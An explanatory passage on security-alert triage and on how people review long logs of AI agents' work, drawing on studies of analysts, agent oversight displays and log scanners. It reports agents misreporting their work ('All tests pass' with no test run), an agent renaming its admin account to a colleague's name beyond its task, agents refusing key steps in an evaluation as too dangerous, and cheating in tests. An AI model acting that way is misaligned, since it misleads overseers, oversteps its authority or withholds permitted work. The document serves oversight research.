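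1. She looks up the tunnel's name in services that list malicious addresses. They have no reports of it.
2. She searches the central log system, known as a SIEM (security information and event management), for what the internal address was doing around 14:07.
3. The network lends addresses to devices for limited periods, so she checks which device had this one at 14:07. If she looked up its current holder, she might blame the wrong person.
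4. She looks up the device in the university's register to find its owner.

Each system has its own login and query format, so she copies values from one browser tab to the next. Then she puts the findings in order:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:41 | Address records | A laptop receives the address |
| 14:02 | SIEM | The laptop downloads Cloudflare's tunnel program |
| 14:07 | Alert | The laptop connects to the tunnel |
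| 14:10–15:20 | SIEM | Small amounts of data pass through the tunnel |
| 15:21 | SIEM | The connection ends |

According to the register, the laptop belongs to a computer science student. The timeline fits a student showing a project to friends, but it also fits an intruder who has taken over the laptop. The analyst closes the alert because she knows that students at this university often set up tunnels. If the same five rows came from a computer in the payroll office, she should escalate the alert.

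Three analysts at the university estimated that investigating an ordinary alert by hand took them 8 to 20 minutes, and an unfamiliar one up to an hour. They spent most of that time collecting evidence rather than judging it.

The number of alerts varies widely between centers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022), and 45 percent of them received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Some worked in centers that received more than 100,000 a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If each alert took 15 minutes to investigate, 20 analysts could get through 640 in an eight-hour shift, which is less than 1 percent of 100,000. Software therefore has to combine or discard most alerts before anyone reads them.

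### Alerts that are true and harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers. One lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." But analysts used "false positive" for both false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, and what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule has detected what it should but the activity is legitimate. The researchers concluded that most of the so-called false positives were benign triggers.

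The interviewees gave several examples of harmless activity that looked suspicious:

- A rule kept reporting outdated versions of Java with known weaknesses, correctly, at companies that had a lot of them.
- A customer's network went quiet on a Friday because its staff had different working days.
- A flood of unusual traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about, although the networking team sat right next to them.
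- A customer was making heavy connections to another company, which it had recently bought.

In each case, the analysts needed a fact that was not in the alert. This is context sensitivity again, but here much of the context is about the organization, and security logs may not record it. For that customer, a silent network was normal on a Friday but could mean on a Tuesday that a server had failed.

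The two problems have different remedies. Better rules can reduce false alarms. One customer sold a folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers type into web forms. The rule was arguably just too crude. A better rule would not help with the Java alerts, because the existing one was already right. Someone has to tell the software, or the analyst, what the organization has decided to tolerate.

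The researchers based their conclusion on what analysts said, and most of the centers were in Britain and belonged to security companies. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because people who regard an alert as correct but harmless may not count it as false.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts on six real cases from their own center. In one case, the company's own scanner had run a scheduled check of its computers for weaknesses and set off 15 alerts with 2,034 logged events in four hours. The researchers rated this case trivial only for people who knew what the scanner was.

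Across all six cases, 83 percent of the decisions were correct, but only 39 percent of the explanations gave the true cause. In at least 44 percent of the answers, an analyst made the right decision without the right reason. Because there were only two possible answers, some of these decisions were probably lucky. An analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may wrongly close the next one that looks like it.

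A team could write an exception that ignores all scans from the scanner's address. But an intruder who took over the scanner could then probe the whole network unnoticed. It would be safer to ignore only scans that run at the scheduled time against the usual computers.

### The base-rate arithmetic

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly harmless alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 events include 5 attacks, and a detector catches 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless events:

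| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless events | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

Of the 54 alerts, 4, or 7 percent, are real attacks. At 15 minutes per alert, the analysts spend 13.5 hours investigating, including 12.5 hours on harmless events. An analyst who closed all 54 without reading them would be right 93 percent of the time but would miss every attack the detector had caught, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage.

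If the detector caught all five attacks, the share of alerts that were real attacks would rise only to 5 in 55, or 9 percent. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 4 in 29, or 14 percent. If the analyst's screen showed local facts that let her dismiss 40 of the false alarms at a glance, 4 of the remaining 14 alerts would be real, or 29 percent. Neither of the last two changes would reveal the attack the detector missed, because that attack raised no alert.

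### Tracing an alert to its cause

A provenance graph links an alert to the events that led to it and those that followed from it. Software draws the graph from the operating system's records. Each running program, file and network connection is a point, and each action, such as starting a program or writing a file, is a link between two points. The analyst can trace the links backward to find the cause of an alert, or forward to find its effects.

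Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, give an example from an exercise at NEC Laboratories America. A receptionist looking for a PDF reader downloads WannaCry, malicious software that spreads between computers and encrypts their files. The computer becomes slow, so a technician runs a diagnostic script on it. The malware and the script each set off an alert for an unusual connection to another computer:

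```
Alert 1: attack
  Before   web browser > downloaded file > unknown program
  ALERT    connection to another computer
  After    print service > new program > many encrypted files

Alert 2: technical support
  Before   diagnostic script > list of programs and settings
  ALERT    connection to another computer
  After    ordinary text tools > contents of the report
```

The alerts look alike on their own, but the events around them are very different. NoDoze, the researchers' program, scores these events by how rare they are in the organization. It divides the number of times that exact event has happened by the number of times the same software has done the same kind of thing to any target. If a browser has made 1,000 connections and 2 were to a certain address, the ratio is 0.002. NoDoze counts an event only once per computer per day, so an intruder can't make an action look normal by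 repeating it.

NoDoze then combines the scores along each chain of events. In simplified form, a chain of three common steps, each with a ratio of 0.5, gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, while one with ratios of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 0.00005. The program ranks alerts by their rarest chains and hides most of the rest of the graph. For the WannaCry alert, this reduced the graph from 5,948 points to 19, few enough for a person to read.

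Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers over five days. Existing software raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from simulated attacks and 314 were false. With the threshold set to keep all 50 attacks, NoDoze removed 84 percent of the false alerts. The researchers estimated that this saved about 90 hours of work, but they assumed 20 minutes per alert and did not time any analysts. They also chose the threshold using the same alerts they used to measure the result, so a new attack could fall below it.

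Rarity is an imperfect sign of an attack. The new security tool in the earlier example was rare but harmless, and an intruder who uses only the administrators' everyday tools may look ordinary. Cutting down the graph can also cause omission errors, so an analyst should be able to restore the full graph. In one of ten detailed attack cases, the program lost 12 percent of the links between programs because the chain was longer than the program's limit.

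Such methods can also be slow. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that they can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, 100,000 alerts a day would keep about 70 computers busy around the clock, so it makes sense to use faster methods first and draw graphs only for the alerts that remain.

### What analysts ask language models

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 percent concerned computer commands, often ones the analyst had found and wanted explained. Another 22 percent were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11 percent concerned code.

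SecurityBrief UK quotes the research team as saying that only 4 percent of requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. The team takes this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts. But analysts had little reason to ask the model for a verdict, because it often couldn't have known the local facts that decide a case. It had no access to the company's systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data.

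The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built at the university did have access. It ran on a small language model inside the network, did the lookups itself and drafted a report. In 2026, six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text for 91 percent of the alerts but kept its verdict for only 67 percent.

Local knowledge explains many of the changed verdicts. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved Cloudflare tunnels, and the assistant had no tool for checking how common tunnels were among students. A designer could supply some of this knowledge by showing how often analysts had closed the same kind of alert as harmless, though that number would include any attacks they had wrongly closed.

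At first, analysts hardly used the assistant because they couldn't easily check what it wrote. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Its share of the center's alerts rose from 1.4 percent in the first four weeks to 47.9 percent in the last four, although other changes and growing familiarity probably helped too. The screenshots couldn't prevent every error. In one report, the assistant named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

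The two heaviest users closed alerts in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They had estimated that closing an alert by hand took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively. The third user took 20.6 minutes, which is no clear improvement on that analyst's own estimate. The researchers estimated the time saved at 30 to 50 percent, but analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant, and nobody independently checked the verdicts. The study therefore can't show how many attacks the analysts and the assistant missed together.

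### Which attacks the models miss

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured missed attacks directly. They replayed four days of recorded activity and gave a language model 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The model had to search the logs and then close or escalate each alert. They tried five common ways of organizing its work: a few quick lookups, step-by-step searching, a majority vote and two kinds of self-review. Every version missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, and the one with quick lookups did best.

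The misses were concentrated among alerts where searches found nothing. The step-by-step version closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 percent when at least one did. Some of those alerts may have been harder, but an empty result can also mean the model searched for the wrong thing. Someone probing a website may request thousands of different pages, each only once. A search for the sender finds all of these requests, but a search for one of the pages finds only a single request that looks harmless.

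Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Most versions also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the investigation.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which works more like a small team. One agent investigates and commits itself to a conclusion, another challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA treats an empty search as an open question and demands more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, which amounts to a stopping rule. It missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts. The average hides a large difference between kinds of attack:

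| Kind of attack alert | Number | Missed with quick lookups | Missed by AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the names of a website's folders | 126 | 40 | 2 |
| Probing a WordPress site for weaknesses | 94 | 47 | 1 |
| Scanning for services or gaining administrator rights | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All of the net improvement was in the first two rows. Five alerts are too few to establish a miss rate, but an intruder who gains administrator rights is far more dangerous than one still guessing folder names. In a second recorded attack, of a different kind, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

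The debate between agents may matter less than it appears. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The full system mainly escalated fewer harmless alerts, one instead of five, but used more than five times as much text. The better detection of attacks seems to have come from how the first agent gathered evidence. The researchers had also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have given it an advantage.

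The main experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so today's best models may miss far fewer attacks with any of these methods. Model choice matters, because with AIDA's instructions the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while another of similar size caught only 9 percent of the attack alerts.

Attacks were also unusually common in the test, at 18 percent of alerts. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2 percent of the harmless alerts. If only 5 in 1,000 alerts were attacks and the same rates held, it would escalate about 17 of every 1,000, and about 5 of those would be real attacks. An analyst could manage that many, provided the system catches the dangerous kinds of attack as well as the common ones.

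### Checking the alerts that nobody escalated

A center that lets software close alerts needs to know how many of the closed alerts were real attacks. Rereading a random sample of the closed alerts is a weak test because the sample can easily miss the few attacks among them, just as a random sample of the documents a search left out can easily miss the few important ones.

The team can learn more by planting simulated attacks in the queue and counting how many get closed. It should include several of each serious kind, such as attempts to gain administrator rights, and report the results for each kind separately. Some should resemble harmless activity that analysts see every day, such as a scan that comes from the company's own scanner but at the wrong hour. For each simulated attack that gets closed, the team can check which searches the analyst or the software ran, which searches found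 nothing, and which local fact would have changed the decision.

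## Reviewing long logs of AI agents' work

A security alert gives the analyst a time and a computer to start from. Someone reviewing an AI agent's log often has only the agent's answer, its own report of what it did, and a record too long to read in full.

### Ninety messages for one trivia question

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes two trivia questions that Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, got wrong. One agent planned the work, and the others browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. When asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A question about a baseball player's 1977 season took 71 messages and 6,368 words.

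Reading the 90 messages takes half an hour at 240 words a minute, and many people could probably have looked up the answer in that time. Developers who build such systems told Epperson and colleagues that they save all the messages in one text file and read through it afterwards.

AGDebugger is a tool meant to make long logs of AI agents' work easier to review. It draws each message as a small rectangle in a column and lets people rewind the agents, edit a message and run the work again from there. Six people had 15 minutes for each failed run and read for about ten minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a plainer version that had no overview or rewinding, although five of the six preferred AGDebugger. Eight other people then got half an hour and a list of the known errors, but only two steered the agents to the right answer.

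### What people miss in a full log

People can read an agent's log and still miss the mistake in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

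In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

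Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

The estimated ticket price illustrates context sensitivity. It looks like any other price in the log, and a reader would suspect it only if they knew the agent had looked for the real price and failed to find it. That failed search may be several screens away in the log.

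### Three ways to shorten the log

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

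People could still open the full log. They had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Specification did best but was the slowest on wrong answers. The first column is based on about two dozen judgments per display, so the best and worst displays differ by only six judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, some of which may have been harder.

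People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a procedure like "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits" is sensible whether or not the agent found the prices. But people also got lost when a display showed little of the process. They went back to the full log eight times with Specification, compared with four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation.

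For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four and an ordinary log for the other four. The counts in this table were calculated from the averages in the paper.

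| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary log. The difference of two judgments came entirely from correct answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary log. People caught errors about 15 percent faster with the new display, but with so few participants this could be due to chance. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is only just statistically significant, but it is the most worrying result because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

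The green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. A real product could easily have the same flaw. Designers should reserve the check mark for requirements that a person or a separate program has checked against the original web page or file, and use a weaker symbol for those that only the agent has confirmed.

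Participants in this study could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Someone who delegates a task to save time is unlikely to do it themselves as a check.

### What agents report about their own work

Many users don't open the log and read only the report that the agent writes when it finishes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents. The typical session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

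These figures sound alarming, but it is doubtful that the share of actions is the right measure. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. Suppose an agent fixing a bug reads 40 files, makes ten edits, runs eight harmless commands and deletes a backup to free up space. Here are two reports it might write:

| Report | Share of actions mentioned | Mentions the deleted backup |
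|---|---|---|
| Lists 30 of the files it read | 51% | No |
| Describes the bug, the main edit, one test and the deletion | 7% | Yes |

The shorter report is far better. A summary is useful to the extent that it includes the facts its reader needs. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about one action in 310 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of those actions that reports mention would be a more useful figure than 9.4 percent.

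False claims are a more serious problem than short reports. One agent wrote "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another wrote that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for only 36. They drew these 99 from the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share of supported claims in all reports is probably higher.

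They also asked whether reports lean toward what the agent had planned to do. For each session, they computed:

score = share of the report's steps that fit the plan − share that fit the log

Steps counted only if they appeared in the same order. The median score was zero, so the typical report did not resemble the plan more than the log. But reports resembled the plan more when agents had departed further from it. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skip the tests but still write a report implying that it did all three.

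Part of this pattern comes from how the score works. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. The score can rise above zero only when the agent departs from its plan. Some correlation would therefore probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The score is also crude, because it sorts all steps into six broad types and a typical report has only four claims. The drift may be real, but the claim about tests that never ran is clearer evidence of what can go wrong.

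Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a display that links every claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marks the claims that have no such action. If the log contained no test run, "All tests pass" would appear with a warning saying so. This remedy doesn't depend on the drift, and it is easier to build than a general lie detector, since software can recognize the commands that run tests.

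### Atlas and AgentGUI

Two newer displays try to make the log itself easier to understand, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a display for researchers who leave an agent to investigate a question and come back later. It draws the run as a tree with the research question at the root. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and each links to the resulting papers, experiments and findings. To keep the tree readable, it groups neighboring rejected branches into one tile until the user zooms in.

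Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers that the agent had found. The median rating for how well the researchers understood the agent's decisions, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. Their workload rating was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas, compared with 12.0 with the chat window.

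All of these are the users' own ratings. Suh and colleagues point out that the study did not measure whether people found more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found that people could feel more confident in their judgments without catching more errors, so good ratings are weak evidence of accurate review.

A more convincing finding is that the rejected and postponed directions were available in both the chat window and the tree but observable mainly in the tree. People often couldn't find them in the chat. In a week when six people used Atlas for their own research, one read a summary that seemed to report a successful experiment, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is only one case, but a log display should reveal this kind of error.

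For Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, the main test was objective. Their display separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results with different visual cues, and it has a timeline of where the time went. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs with AgentGUI and with the dashboard that comes with the agent software:

| | Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
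| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

One person got only half the answers right with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would be about 84 percent, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. Users also rated AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating.

People knew from the questions what to look for, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. The experiment therefore shows that AgentGUI reduces clutter, but not whether people would notice a mistake that nobody had asked them about. A better test of either display would plant errors, such as an estimated price or a failed download, in half of the logs and count how many people find them without a hint.

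### A right number from a wrong method

Checking the final answer is the quickest form of review, but it can miss a serious error. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to find out whether fruit flies move at a different speed when a small light is on. The laboratory computes averages for each fly and then averages across the flies.

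The agent's result was within the allowed margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after the team looked at how the agent had worked and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average.

With invented numbers, the problem looks like this:

| | Change in speed, first experiment | Change in speed, second experiment |
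|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 2 | 2 |
| Fly B | 5 | 5 |
| Fly C | 8 | 14 |
| True average | 5 | 7 |
| Agent's result, from fly B alone | 5 | 5 |

A reviewer who compares only the final numbers would approve the method after the first experiment and get a wrong answer from it in the second. A display could expose the error with one extra line, such as "flies used: 1 of 3". The designer can add that line only if she knows the number of flies matters, so she has to ask people in the field which facts show that a method is sound.

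The lead researcher had a similar check for another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something went wrong before the agent classified anything. Passi and Singh use this example to argue that displays should show the few signs that let a user recognize a failure in time to act, rather than every detail of the agent's work.

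Even a well-chosen sign may not reveal an error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If the agent moves data between the two kinds without adjusting for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the plot still looks normal. Software can catch this error better than a person looking at the plot, for example by checking that a known event has the same frame number in both files.

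### How to review one log

Reading a log from start to finish is thorough but slow, so it helps to know where errors tend to start. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs. In the typical run, the error began 18 percent of the way through, which is about message 16 in a log of 90, and the failure became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it.

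The model that read the logs had been told that every run had failed, and hindsight can make early evidence look more obvious than it was. The figures also don't measure how often successful runs contain the same ignored contradictions. They are still a sensible guide for someone who already has reason to think a run went wrong.

Wang and colleagues also retell a case in which the agent did something nobody had asked for. In a simulated company, it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It was logged in as an administrator and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The name change was one of 98 actions, and the agent never reversed it. A reviewer who asked only why the task had failed might have stopped at the unanswered message and missed the name change.

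The following procedure is a rule of thumb based on these cases:

1. **Write down what a good result requires.** Do this before reading the agent's report, and include the method as well as the answer. For the aquarium, every price must come from the official site.
2. **Look at the result itself.** Open the shopping cart, the file or the database. The pizza order shows why the log alone is not enough.
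3. **Find the proof for each claim in the report.** Start with outcomes such as "the bug is fixed", and look for the action that tested them.
4. **List what the agent assumed or failed to find.** Search for failed downloads, estimates and limits that the agent set itself. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed discovered by accident that an agent had used 20 samples instead of 2,000.
5. **Check every action that changed something outside the task.** Deletions, payments, messages and changes to accounts belong here, even if the final answer is right.
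6. **Read the first fifth closely.** Note what the agent came to believe, then search the rest of the log for evidence against it.
7. **Redo one small part independently.** Recalculate the result for two flies, or look up one price.

Software could collect the relevant passages for steps 3 to 5. The reviewer should then read those passages in the log instead of relying on a language model's account of them.

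### How to review thousands of logs

No one can apply this procedure to 10,000 runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects the methods that the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations use for large collections of logs. The central tool is a scanner, a program that searches logs for a particular pattern. A simple scanner looks for certain words, and a more flexible one uses a language model to read and classify the log.

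Their main example is a test of hacking skills on which a model had done unexpectedly badly. They suspected that something other than a lack of skill was lowering its scores.

1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. **Organize the logs.** They put the logs in one format, recorded the model, task and score for each, and removed incomplete runs.
3. **Read some by hand.** They looked at low-scoring runs and found agents that refused to take key steps because these seemed "too dangerous".
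4. **Refine the question.** "Why are the scores low?" became a question about how often the agents refused.
5. **Build a scanner.** A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other words. They then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to a refusal that lasted the whole run.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its classifications with a person's.
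7. **Use the results.** In UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a shorter guide to the same steps, the institute gives the example of repairing a test environment after a scanner finds that agents keep calling a tool they don't have.

Removing incomplete runs can hide a problem, so it is better to count them first. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs from one collection and found that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of them. In those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

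A reviewer who reads only failed runs by hand will miss agents that cheated, because cheating usually looks like success. CAISI, a US government center, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it uses similar tools to find cheating in its own tests. Dubois and colleagues recommend including runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, nearly reached a time or length limit, or solved a hard task when the same agent failed an easy one.

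A scanner based on a language model can do the wrong task. In the hacking example, it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the log. Such scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the log, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the relevant passage, which a reviewer can check in a few minutes. Dubois and colleagues also advise splitting long logs into pieces, although this can separate related events, such as the estimate of a ticket price and the failed search for the real one.

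### How many logs to read

Reading a random sample is the obvious alternative to a scanner, but it works badly for rare problems. Suppose that 1 run in 200 is bad and the reviewer reads 60 runs at random:

chance of finding at least one bad run = 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ = 0.26

She has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad run. If she finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad run when the rate is 1 in 200, she would have to read about 600 runs. If each took half an hour, as the 90 messages about presidents did, this would take 300 hours.

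A scanner changes the arithmetic. Suppose that a collection of 10,000 runs has the same rate, so 50 are bad, and that a scanner catches 80 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged run in six is bad, as expected when a problem is rare. But if checking each cited passage takes five minutes, the reviewer finds 40 bad runs in 20 hours. If she instead read 60 whole logs chosen at random, she would spend 30 hours and find 0.3 bad runs on average.

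This works only if the scanner catches 80 percent of the bad runs, and reviewers can't establish that by reading only the flagged runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported each of the 99 claims they later checked by hand. Of the 33 claims the model called unsupported, 26 were, or 79 percent. But 63 of the 99 claims were unsupported, and the model accepted the other 37. Someone who checked only the claims it rejected would have thought it fairly reliable, much as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study trusted a search that had missed most of the relevant documents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts about unsupported claims.

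Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that people also label runs that the scanner did not flag, ideally without knowing the scanner's results. In the example, a random sample of 60 unflagged runs would have a 6 percent chance of including any of the ten bad ones. If the reviewer read 100 unflagged runs and found one bad run, her best estimate would be about 98 missed runs, more than twice as many as the scanner had caught. If she found none, the scanner could still have missed almost 300.

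Planting known bad runs is more efficient, as in a security center, and some of them can be written or altered for the purpose. If the scanner catches 24 of 30 such runs, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. It depends on how much harm a missed run would do, and 30 obvious cases test the scanner less well than 30 that vary in wording, length and type of mistake. A team should also repeat the validation whenever it changes the model behind the scanner, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

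A scanner also finds only what someone thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category where the model can put logs that seem odd for a reason not on the list. Someone should still occasionally read a few randomly chosen logs in full. This rarely turns up a problem that affects 1 run in 200, but it is a good way to discover an unforeseen problem that affects 1 in 10.

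### Whether users can do this alone

Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to keep AI agents safe without giving them what they need to do it. Users can stop an agent, but they often can't tell when they should. Passi and Singh want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organizations that use agents to give users the time, training and authority to inspect it. Otherwise, they warn, users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented.

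Passi and Singh's own example only partly supports their argument. The laboratory's team did discover that the agent had used a single fly, but they were specialists who knew the correct method and whose project was to test agents. The case mainly shows how much knowledge and time a good review takes. The strongest evidence that ordinary users struggle comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers after about four minutes each. Participants still accepted 11 when they used a display that experienced designers had built for this purpose. Passi and Singh's case for giving developers more responsibility therefore needs a caution, since this will help only if developers test their displays by measuring how many errors people catch.

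Even a careful reader can't discover that a search for a price failed if the software didn't record it. Users also have limited time. An employee who delegates 20 tasks a day, each with a log as long as the one about presidents, would need ten hours a day to read them all. If her manager asks her to review everything, she will read the agents' reports and perhaps skim a few logs. The manager would do better to decide openly which runs get a full review. He could require one for every run that deleted files, spent money or sent messages outside the company, add a random sample of the rest, and set aside working hours for the reading.
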